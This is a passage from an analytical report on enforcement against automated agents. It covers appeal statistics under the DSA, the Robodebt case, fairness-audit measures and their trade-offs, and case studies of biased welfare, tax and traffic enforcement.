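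Under the American design, a revoked vehicle can return only by enrolling again. The authority couldn't reinstate the old certificates without exposing the car to tracking, because the published revocation list contains data that lets anyone link the vehicle's later certificates to each other. ETSI's reporting specification includes no remedy either, though a road authority may have its own procedure.

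Rigazzi, Tassi and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Certificate Revocation List Distribution for Secure V2X Communications*, call handling wrongly revoked identities an open research question, but they mean only false matches caused by compressing the revocation list. Compression saves bandwidth, but the compressed list sometimes matches a certificate that was never revoked. In their simulation, each vehicle has 1,000 certificates and the target rate for false matches is one in 1,000, so an honest vehicle would have about one certificate that matches by chance. Each vehicle checks the certificate it is using against the latest list and switches to a backup if it finds a match. This doesn't help a vehicle that the authority put on the list by mistake.

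A workable procedure could start with a message to the owner and a test at an approved garage. The garage would send a signed result to the authority, which would remove the old entry and issue new certificates within a day. If the garage found no fault, the authority would pay for the test and examine the vehicles that made the reports. If the garage found and repaired a loose antenna, the owner would pay for the repair but would not have to enrol from the beginning.

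### Overturn rates under the DSA

The DSA has produced the largest set of figures on appeals. They cover social media and other online platforms, where both software and people make the original decisions.

| Source and cases | Number of cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission: appeals to the platforms themselves, first two years | 165 million | 30% |
| European Commission: out-of-court bodies, first half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
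| Appeals Centre Europe: all cases where it saw the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe: removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe: suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Appeals Centre Europe: all decisions, including defaults | 10,285 | 88% |

The first two rows come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The centre's 59% includes disputes from people who wanted a platform to remove someone else's post, so the 52% and 35% are more relevant to punishment. The 88% mostly measures how often platforms failed to send the content.

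Winning also doesn't guarantee a remedy. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report figures from User Rights, another out-of-court body. When User Rights reviewed the substance of platforms' decisions, it found 72.1% unjustified. TikTok handled content as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta did so in only about 13%. Complainants eventually got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and less than 7% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more.

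### Why appeal figures don't measure error

Suppose an enforcer imposes 1,000 punishments, of which 150 are wrong. If 20% of the innocent agents and 4% of the guilty ones appeal, reviewers receive 30 + 34 = 64 appeals. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they overturn the 30 wrong punishments that were appealed. Those 30 are 47% of the appeals and 3% of all punishments, while the true error rate is 15%.

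An enforcer that wants to look good can report that it reversed 3% of its punishments, and a critic can report that it lost almost half of its appeals. Both figures are correct, but neither shows how often it punishes innocent agents. If e is the true error rate and a_I and a_G are the shares of innocent and guilty agents that appeal, a perfect reviewer overturns this share of appeals:

$$V = \frac{e\,a_I}{e\,a_I + (1-e)\,a_G}$$

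| Wrong punishments per 1,000 | Innocent agents that appeal | Guilty agents that appeal | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned | Share of punishments overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20% | 4% | 64 | 30 | 47% | 3% |
| 150 | 60% | 4% | 124 | 90 | 73% | 9% |
| 150 | 20% | 40% | 370 | 30 | 8% | 3% |
| 50 | 60% | 2% | 49 | 30 | 61% | 3% |

The enforcer in the last row makes a third as many mistakes as the one in the first row, but a larger share of the appeals against it succeed. In the third row, guilty operators appeal more often, perhaps because an appeal postpones the penalty, and this makes the same enforcer seem accurate.

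Innocent operators have many reasons not to appeal. The time needed to contest a fine may cost more than the fine itself, or an operator with a thousand agents may never notice the fine. The Commission's 30% therefore doesn't mean that platforms got 30% of their decisions wrong.

Measuring the error rate requires a random sample of all punishments, appealed or not, as in routine review. Appeals are still useful for finding out what kinds of mistakes occur, especially when they contain information the enforcer never recorded.

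### When agents appeal by the thousand

Software lets agents appeal with very little effort. If each review takes 30 minutes, the 64 appeals in the example take 32 hours to review. If every punished agent appeals automatically, the 1,000 appeals take 500 hours. The number of appeals can rise quickly even when people file them by hand. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 of them as inadmissible.

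A refundable deposit discourages hopeless appeals because the operator gets it back only after winning. Let F be the fine at stake, r the chance of winning and D the deposit. If the appeal doesn't postpone the fine, it doesn't pay when

$$D > \frac{r\,F}{1-r}$$

Suppose the fine is 625 and reviewers mistakenly cancel 5% of correct penalties. A deposit of 33 is enough to make appeals unprofitable for guilty operators. An innocent operator with a 90% chance of winning can expect to recover 562.50 and lose about 3.30, so appealing is still worthwhile. Less accurate reviews require larger deposits. If reviewers mistakenly cancelled 20% of correct penalties, the deposit would have to be above 156.

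Even a low deposit can be unfair to a small operator. If a fault in the enforcer's map produces 40 false fines, the operator must pay 1,320 in deposits on top of 25,000 in fines. A small operator may give up over a sum that a large company may hardly notice. A slow review also ties up the money for longer. The market could take a single deposit for all penalties with the same cause, make the first appeal free, or charge only operators whose appeals are clearly unfounded. The DSA is closest to the last option. Appeals Centre Europe charges users nothing to file, but platforms must temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often submit clearly unfounded ones, after first warning them.

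Johnson proposes limiting how many disputes each agent may file in a given period, with agents losing reputation for frivolous disputes and gaining it for successful ones. Johnson's simulation did not test these limits, so there is no evidence of how well they work. In a market, the limit should apply to operators instead of agents, and successful appeals shouldn't count towards it. Otherwise, an operator with a limit of ten couldn't contest an eleventh false punishment in the same period.

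A sudden flood of appeals can also signal a real fault. If 300 operators blame the same outdated map, software can group their cases by map version, and a person can investigate a few. If the map was wrong, the decision should apply to everyone the map affected, including those who never appealed.

### Correcting every case with the same fault

Suppose one fault causes 2,000 false punishments and 20% of the innocent operators appeal. Even if every appeal succeeds, 1,600 false punishments remain. The enforcer has to find these itself by searching its decision records for the faulty map, clock or software version, which was difficult with the withdrawn speed cameras in England. It should then cancel the penalties and repay the money without waiting for anyone to apply.

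The appeal process also has to trace later decisions that relied on the false findings. An agent may have received a heavy penalty for a third breach when it had committed only two. A reporter may have gained reputation from an accusation that the enforcer wrongly confirmed, then used that reputation to bring about further punishments.

Valve, which runs the game store Steam, doesn't let players appeal to its support staff against bans from its automatic anti-cheat system, but it removes bans that it finds to be wrong. In July 2010 it lifted about 12,000 bans on players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and gave those players a free game. Steam had updated a file on their disks while the game was still using the old version in memory, and the anti-cheat system flagged the mismatch as cheating. The players didn't have to file anything to get this remedy, but the system offers little to a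 single honest player with an unusual problem.

### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, appeals corrected individual cases but not the fault behind them. The scheme automated enforcement against people and involved no AI agents. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how the government used it from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim welfare payments.

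The scheme took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she received benefits. Averaging her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If she couldn't explain the difference, the scheme declared that she owed a debt, so she had to disprove a claim that rested on the assumption that her income was even.

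The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. A tribunal rejected income averaging in many appeals, and government lawyers had warned that it might be unlawful, but the scheme continued until November 2019. Each ruling settled only one person's case, and nobody in charge treated it as a reason to stop and examine the others.

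The government later refunded or cancelled debts. A first settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, including legal costs. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this money as interest for certain victims. A public inquiry then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about it. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation and the commission of the company that funded the lawsuit. Up to A$60 million is for running the payment scheme and A$13.5 million for legal costs.

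Victims can choose between a quick standard payment and a slower individual assessment. Those who paid more than they owed can receive A$1,750 without further evidence. Those who paid nothing, or no more than they owed, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them. Victims can receive much more through an individual assessment, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The judge noted many documented cases of deaths connected to the scheme. The settlement also covers people close to someone who died, if the false debt contributed to the death and they suffered psychiatric illness as a result.

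According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm that runs the payment scheme expects to make the standard payments between October 2026 and March 2027. It expects to start the individual payments in mid-2028, more than eight years after robodebt ended.

Only people who registered by the final deadline in May 2026 can receive anything. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 did, or 29% of the 433,000 people with false debts, although some may not qualify. One person objected in court that poor and vulnerable victims might not realise they had to register, because the first settlement had not required it. Any leftover compensation money goes back to the government. The government's records show whom it took money from, so it could probably have sent the A$1,750 to most people who had overpaid,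 without asking them to register.

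## Auditing whether punishment is fair

Appeals can correct individual cases, but they can't show whether wrong penalties fall mainly on one group, because some groups appeal more than others. A fairness audit has to compare many cases, including those of agents the enforcer never punished.

### Which groups to compare

The choice of groups to compare partly determines what an audit can find, because an enforcer can treat men and women alike and still punish one neighbourhood twice as often as another. When penalties affect people, discrimination law provides a starting list of characteristics to check, including ethnicity, sex, religion, disability and age. Neighbourhood is worth adding because it often correlates with ethnicity or income.

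Agents have none of these characteristics, but an auditor can group them in other ways. Unequal errors between agents matter morally when people bear the loss and could not reasonably have avoided it. When only firms bear the loss, the errors mainly distort competition.

| Agents grouped by | Who loses if errors are unequal | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Operator size | Small firms and sole traders | For competition, but morally if a person's living depends on the agent |
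| Model family | The model's supplier and its customers | For competition, especially if a rival supplier built the enforcer |
| Language | Operators who work in that language | Morally, because language often goes with ethnicity |
| Vehicle type | Owners and passengers of older cars | Morally, because they are often poorer and may lose safety warnings |
| Newness | Operators that joined recently | For competition, but morally if they are people starting to earn a living |

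An enforcer can also disadvantage a group that its rules never mention. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) studied a scoring rule that the Dutch student-grant agency used from 2012 to 2023 to choose whom to check for improper claims. The rule gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, in vocational education or living near their parents. Students with a non-European migration background fitted this description more often than other students. The agency scored more than 350,000 students, and the discrimination went unnoticed for over ten years. In 2024 the government apologised and announced 61 million euros in compensation.

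The agency held no data on ethnicity, so the first auditors obtained totals by origin from the national statistics office. Holstege and colleagues then tested a method that doesn't need such data. Software repeatedly splits the students into clusters with similar characteristics and looks for a cluster with an unusually high share of high-risk labels. It then checks that cluster on students it had set aside. The cluster it found consisted largely of vocational students living near their parents, which matched the first audit. A market could use this method when nobody knows which agents to compare, but the method only shows who gets flagged more often and can't determine whether those flags are wrong.

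### Four measures of the same punishments

Suppose a market has 10,000 agents. The 8,000 in group A have traded for years, and the 2,000 in group B joined in the last three months.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Violators | 400 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Violators punished | 360 | 180 |
| Innocent agents punished | 76 | 54 |
| Punished, as a share of all agents | 5.5% | 11.7% |
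| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 3% |
| Innocent agents, as a share of those punished | 17% | 23% |

The punishment rate per head, which shows how the burden is spread, is 2.1 times as high in group B. Anyone with a list of penalties can calculate it without knowing who was guilty. But without that information, a higher rate could reflect a biased enforcer or a group that breaks the rule more often.

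The true positive rate shows whether violators in one group escape punishment more easily. Here they don't, so an enforcer that published only this figure would look fair. The false positive rate measures the risk that an agent that keeps the rules will be punished, which is three times as high for newcomers. The last row shows how reliable a penalty is as evidence of guilt. A buyer who avoids every punished seller would be wrong about 23% of the punished sellers in group B.

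The most important measure depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that only leads to a second look. For detention, it says that due process requires equal false positive rates. Automated punishment is closer to detention, so an auditor should normally look at the false positive rate first.

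*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) raises a serious objection to relying on the false positive rate alone. A group can have a higher rate because the enforcer demands less evidence against it, or because the group breaks the rule more often. In a group with many violators, more of the innocent agents may look suspicious, for example because they use the same badly chosen settings. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all.

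In the example, B's higher violation rate is unlikely to fully explain the difference between the groups. If the enforcer had equally good evidence about both groups and used one threshold, a higher violation rate would normally raise B's false positive rate but lower the share of innocent agents among the B agents it punishes. Both figures are higher in B. The difference between the shares, 17% and 23%, could be chance, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, but B's share should have been the lower of the two. The auditor should therefore check whether the enforcer uses a lower threshold for newcomers or knows too little about them.

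### Why the measures can't all be equal

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), Chouldechova derived an equation that links these measures. Let b be a group's violation rate and D the share of innocent agents among those punished. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b} \cdot \frac{D}{1-D} \cdot \text{TPR}$$

For group B, this gives a false positive rate of (0.10/0.90) × (0.231/0.769) × 0.90 = 0.03. If two groups have the same D and the same true positive rate but different violation rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the enforcer never punishes an innocent agent.

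The next table keeps group A and the 90% true positive rate unchanged and varies only the number of innocent agents punished in group B.

| What the enforcer makes equal | Innocent agents punished in B | B's false positive rate | Innocent share of those punished in B | B's punishment rate compared with A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the true positive rate | 54 | 3% | 23% | 2.1 times |
| The false positive rate as well | 18 | 1% | 9% | 1.8 times |
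| The innocent share instead | 38 | 2.1% | 17% | 2.0 times |

With equal false positive rates, a penalty is weaker evidence of guilt in group A than in group B. Punishing the same share of each group would be worse, because the enforcer could then punish only 109 agents in B, and at least 91 of the 200 violators there would escape even if everyone it punished were guilty. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites proofs that any two of equal punishment rates, equal error rates and equally reliable scores conflict when the groups' violation rates differ.

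Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reply that few people need exact equality. If small gaps are acceptable, many systems can come close on several measures at once, even when violation rates differ moderately. In the example, an enforcer that punished 27 innocent agents in B would have a false positive rate of 1.5%, half a percentage point from A's, and an innocent share of 13%, four points from A's.

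This is a good answer to anyone who uses the equation as an excuse for doing nothing. But Bell and colleagues suggest that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be satisfactory, depending on the context. The original enforcer, with false positive rates of 3% and 1%, would meet the 2-point limit even though it puts innocent newcomers at three times the risk of punishment. When error rates are this low, an auditor should set a limit on the ratio between groups as well as on the difference.

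### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam faced the same conflict when it built Smart Check, a program that screened welfare applications. Smart Check flagged people for investigation rather than punishing agents, and officials made the final decisions. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an outside audit of the program. The model scored each application on 15 features, none of which recorded the applicant's sex or ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

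| The city's first model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and worse for Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city decided to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

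The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among those who had needed investigation, and did the reverse among the rest. This nearly closed the gap the city had chosen to measure, but the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents.

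In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were about as likely to find something as before. The city announced in November 2023 that it would drop the project.

Lighthouse Reports could explain the extra flags but not why the bias changed direction. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's ordinary process flagged about 7% of welfare recipients, so the threshold was probably too low. An enforcer that passes a fairness audit before launch therefore needs another on live cases soon after launch.

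Amsterdam at least measured the bias and stopped the program. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. But Amsterdam's public description of Smart Check, *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists the program as out of use and still repeats the favourable analysis from before the pilot.

### Finding out who was innocent

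In the market example, the auditor knows who broke the rules. A real auditor can't learn this from the enforcer's records, which list only what the enforcer flagged as violations. One remedy is to inspect agents at random, whether or not the enforcer flagged them.

For years, the United States tax authority, the IRS, has examined a random sample of tax returns almost line by line, in addition to its ordinary inspections. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used nearly 72,000 of these random inspections, along with records of about 780,000 inspections in all. The IRS doesn't record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. They estimated that Black taxpayers were inspected at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others.

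Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low-income workers. Elzayn and colleagues used the random inspections to simulate other ways of choosing whom to inspect. If the IRS had looked for the largest total of unpaid tax, it would have inspected Black claimants less often than other claimants. Its actual programme looked for people who claimed too much credit, which led to more inspections of Black claimants. The choice of which violation to pursue can produce a disparity even if the selection is blind to race. A market that automatically punishes late delivery but ignores price-fixing could likewise shift punishment towards small operators.

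Auditors can also plant cases to get another source of known answers. They run test agents that are certain to follow the rules, give them realistic histories, and count how many the enforcer punishes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrongful punishment rates of 1% in one group and 3% in another, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor needs about 765 known-innocent cases in each group. Detecting smaller differences requires many more cases.

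| False positive rates to tell apart | Known-innocent cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 282 |
| 1% and 3% | 765 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,313 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,739 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | 7,821 |

Some agents in a random sample will be violators, so the auditor would have to inspect about 806 agents in A and 850 in B to find 765 innocent agents in each group. At ten minutes each, the inspections would take 276 hours.

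When violations are rare, the auditor can estimate the false positive rate with less work by investigating only the 670 punished agents. This identifies the innocent ones, 76 in group A and 54 in group B. The auditor then assumes that every unpunished agent kept the rules. This assumption is wrong for 20 agents in group B, but it changes that group's estimated rate only from 3.00% to 2.97%.

The shortcut can't measure how many violators escape punishment. Only about 5 in every 1,000 unpunished agents in A are violators, so random inspection finds them slowly. Auditors can get an answer sooner by using test agents that deliberately commit harmless violations.

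A group of 300 agents can't supply 765 cases at once, so the auditor has to combine cases from several months. The auditor also can't compare dozens of groups and report whichever looks worst, because with 20 comparisons at the 5% level, one will on average appear unfair by chance. Holstege and colleagues used a standard correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons.

### Who was on the road

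Punishment per head can also mislead when one group is more active. Suppose each newcomer makes 100 trades a month and each established agent makes 50. The enforcer then punishes group A 1.09 times per 1,000 trades and group B 1.17 times, so most of the 2.1-fold difference per head disappears. The auditor needs a measure of activity that doesn't come from the enforcer's records.

In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (2024), Xu, Smart and colleagues used mobile phone location data to estimate who drives on each street in Chicago, then compared this with who received speed-camera tickets and whom the police stopped. The study used data on 46 million trips on a single day in 2020, and on about 650,000 police stops and over 700,000 camera tickets from 2019, according to the University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by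 police* (2024).

| Streets where | Share of camera tickets | Share of police stops |
|---|---|---|
| Half the drivers are Black | 54% to Black drivers | 70% of Black drivers |
| Half the drivers are white | Just under 50% to white drivers | Under 20% of white drivers |

The cameras' tickets matched the drivers on the road much better than the police stops did. The comparison isn't exact, because the trips come from one day in a different year and the two kinds of enforcement deal with different offences. In *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, an article for general readers, Xu and colleagues note that over half of the stops in 2023 concerned licence plates, registration or equipment. Such faults may be more common among people who can't afford a newer car. That could account for part of the gap between 54% and 70%, but officers, unlike cameras, can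 also choose whom to stop for a broken light.

The same city's cameras look far less even when tickets are counted per household instead of per driver. ProPublica analysed tickets from red-light and speed cameras between 2015 and 2019 and found that households in majority-Black postal areas received about four tickets each, more than twice as many as households in majority-white areas. Both findings can be correct, because people in some neighbourhoods drive more, and on different roads.

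ProPublica compared two speed cameras on roads with a limit of 30 miles an hour. One stands on a four-lane road beside a steel plant in a majority-Black neighbourhood, and in 2020 it issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 miles an hour over the limit. The other stands on a two-lane street with a pedestrian island, next to a park in a whiter and richer area, and it issued five. Xu and colleagues call the cameras "equal opportunity ticketers", but even a camera that measures every car correctly can stand on a road whose design encourages speeding.

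Removing the cameras might not help the people who get the tickets. A study for the city found that speed cameras reduced the expected number of fatal and severe crashes by 15%, and Black residents die in traffic at twice the rate of white residents. Narrowing the road would reduce both speeding and fines. The equivalent in a market is to fix a confusing default setting that leads newcomers to break a rule.

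Where the enforcer looks also affects who is punished. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* examined speeding stops in ten American cities. Areas containing 10% of the residents accounted for 56% to 76% of the stops, so small changes in where police worked could produce large disparities. These disparities did not always disadvantage the same group. Similarly, if a warehouse has sensors in only a few aisles, punishment will fall on whichever robots work there.

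### Cases that differ only in the operator

Comparisons between groups are open to dispute because the groups may have behaved differently. A matched-pair test avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same case that differ only in the operator's name. It makes the same change as the earlier test of explanations, but across many cases. Any systematic difference in verdicts must then come from the operator's identity.

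Suppose the auditor submits 400 such pairs, one version naming a large company and the other a small one. In 370 pairs, both versions get the same verdict. In 24 pairs the enforcer punishes only the small company, and in 6 only the large one. If size made no difference, the 30 unequal pairs should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would arise by chance about once in 700 tests.

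Pairs sometimes occur naturally. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* uses data on 54,170 drivers whom police recorded as Hispanic at one stop and white at another. It compares how often officers searched these drivers under each description. An auditor could similarly compare how often an agent was punished before and after it changed its name or moved to another operator, if its software stayed the same.

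Matched pairs can't detect the kind of discrimination in the Dutch student-grant system. Its rule used only education, age and distance from the parents' home, so changing the name on the form would not have changed the score. An audit therefore needs matched pairs to test whether an enforcer reacts to identity itself, and group comparisons to test whether neutral rules affect some groups more harshly.

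### Like breaches, like penalties

An enforcer can choose the right agents to punish and still punish some of them more severely than others for similar breaches. To check this, the auditor groups breaches by the rule broken, the size of the breach and the agent's previous record, then compares the penalties within each group. This requires a measurement of each breach that does not come from the enforcer.

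*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used location records from the rideshare company Lyft to calculate the speeds of 222,838 drivers in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely than white drivers to receive a speeding ticket, and they paid 23% to 34% more in fines. Differences in accidents or repeat offences did not explain these gaps.

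Police officers, not machines, made these decisions. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago cautions that the results may not hold beyond Lyft drivers or Florida, and suggests that speed cameras could reduce selective enforcement. A fixed penalty table would remove an officer's discretion over the size of the penalty. If a language model chooses the size instead, the auditor has to repeat this comparison for the model.

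Equal fines can also cost people unequal amounts. A 100-dollar camera ticket in Chicago can grow to 244 dollars with late penalties. According to the city's researchers, almost half of low-income residents' tickets lead to extra charges, compared with 17% of upper-income residents' tickets. The auditor should therefore compare what people ended up paying.

Penalties that rise with each offence amplify any difference in false positive rates. If the enforcer in the example judges each agent once a month and its errors are independent, 0.6% of innocent agents in group A and 4.9% of those in group B would be punished at least twice in a year. The threefold difference in false positive rates becomes an eightfold difference in the risk of being treated as a repeat offender.

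### Agents that discriminate together

So far the auditor has examined one enforcer. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) argue that a group of agents can discriminate even if every agent passes its own fairness check. Their example is lending. They work at the bank Santander but present no evidence about the bank's systems.

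Each agent estimates how reliable an applicant is and subtracts something for uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = \text{estimate} - \lambda \cdot \text{uncertainty}$$

The constant λ sets how cautious the agent is. The fairness check requires only that applicants with the same score get the same decision. Suppose λ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, and two applicants both have an estimate of 0.7. The applicant with a long record has an uncertainty of 0.30, scores 0.55 and passes. The applicant with a short record has an uncertainty of 0.65, scores 0.375 and fails. All the agents apply their rules consistently but turn away newcomers who are just as reliable as the applicants they accept.

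De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 such agents and two equally creditworthy groups. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, even though no agent failed its check. When a central monitor tracked the overall gap and restricted the most cautious agents, the gap stayed at about 5 points.

The simulation proves that collective discrimination is possible, but doesn't show how often it happens. The gap grew largely because the simulation was built to raise λ by a small random amount at almost every step. The fairness check was also weak, because comparing approval rates by group would have exposed each agent separately. The central monitor measured the true gap without delay or error, which a real monitor could not do. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation doesn't estimate real effects on credit.

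The mechanism still matters for automated punishment, because newcomers have short records everywhere. If five markets each wrongly suspend 3% of newcomers and their errors are independent, about 14% of newcomers lose access to at least one market, but almost none lose access to all five. If the markets share one reputation service, the same 3% may lose access to all five. An auditor who checks one market at a time will find the same rate in both cases, so someone has to compare the suspension lists of all five markets to tell them apart.

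### Detectors that learn from past punishments

When an enforcer uses past findings to decide where to inspect, an old bias can look like evidence. Suppose two groups are the same size and 5% of each break the rules. The enforcer makes 400 inspections in the first group and 600 in the second, and finds 20 and 30 violations. If it divides each year's inspections in proportion to the previous year's findings, it will keep making 400 and 600, and the second group will keep appearing to have 50% more violators.

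The difference grows if the enforcer gives extra weight to the group with more findings. If it allocates inspections in proportion to the square of the previous year's findings, the second group gets about 692 inspections in the second year and 835 in the third.

An auditor can detect this by dividing violations by inspections, which gives 5% in both groups. This works only if the enforcer picks people to inspect at random within each group. It also fails if the findings are biased. Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations that staff had labelled using their own judgment, so if an official was quicker to find fault with foreign applicants, the model would have learned the same bias.

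The safest remedy is to keep a fixed share of inspections random and to train new detectors mainly on those. After journalists exposed the Dutch student-grant algorithm, the minister suspended it and the agency chose students for home visits at random, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*. When reviewers cancel a penalty, the enforcer should also remove it from the training data. Unappealed penalties should be recorded as unverified, not as correct.

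### Independence, access and power

Auditors who work closely with an enforcer often see more than independent auditors but are less free to criticise it. The team that studied tax inspections included IRS and Treasury employees and had access to individual tax records. In return, it had to keep details of how the IRS selects people confidential. Lighthouse Reports chose its own questions, but data protection law prevented Amsterdam from handing over individual cases, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals.

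That arrangement protects applicants' privacy, and Lighthouse Reports thinks it could become a model for other audits. But it requires trusting the city, which could have sent false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, though the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. A market could reduce the need for trust by letting an auditor inspect a random sample of full records on the market's computers and check them against the totals.

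Some laws already require outside auditors. Holstege and colleagues cite New York City, which has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. They add that auditors often struggle to get data and that audit reports aren't always published. A common fund like the one suggested for appeals would keep the enforcer from choosing a lenient auditor or dismissing one for its findings.

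An audit may change nothing even when the auditor has good access. In April 2020, two professors at the University of Illinois Chicago showed the city that its cameras sent the most tickets to mainly Black ZIP codes. The city hired them to study the problem further. Six months later, before they had finished, the mayor proposed lowering the speed at which cameras issue tickets, and the council agreed. ProPublica found that the disparities persisted after the change. The mayor's policy chief cited a sharp rise in traffic deaths, a serious reason for the change, but nothing obliged the city to respond to the researchers' findings before it expanded the fines.

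A market's rules can create that obligation in advance. For example, they could let the auditor publish its report without the enforcer's consent, and require the enforcer to correct a disparity or justify it publicly within 30 days. If one group's false positive rate under a rule is more than 1.5 times another's and chance is an unlikely explanation, automatic penalties under that rule would stop until the enforcer passes a new audit. They should stop for every group, because suspending them only for newcomers would let any violator avoid them by registering a new agent.
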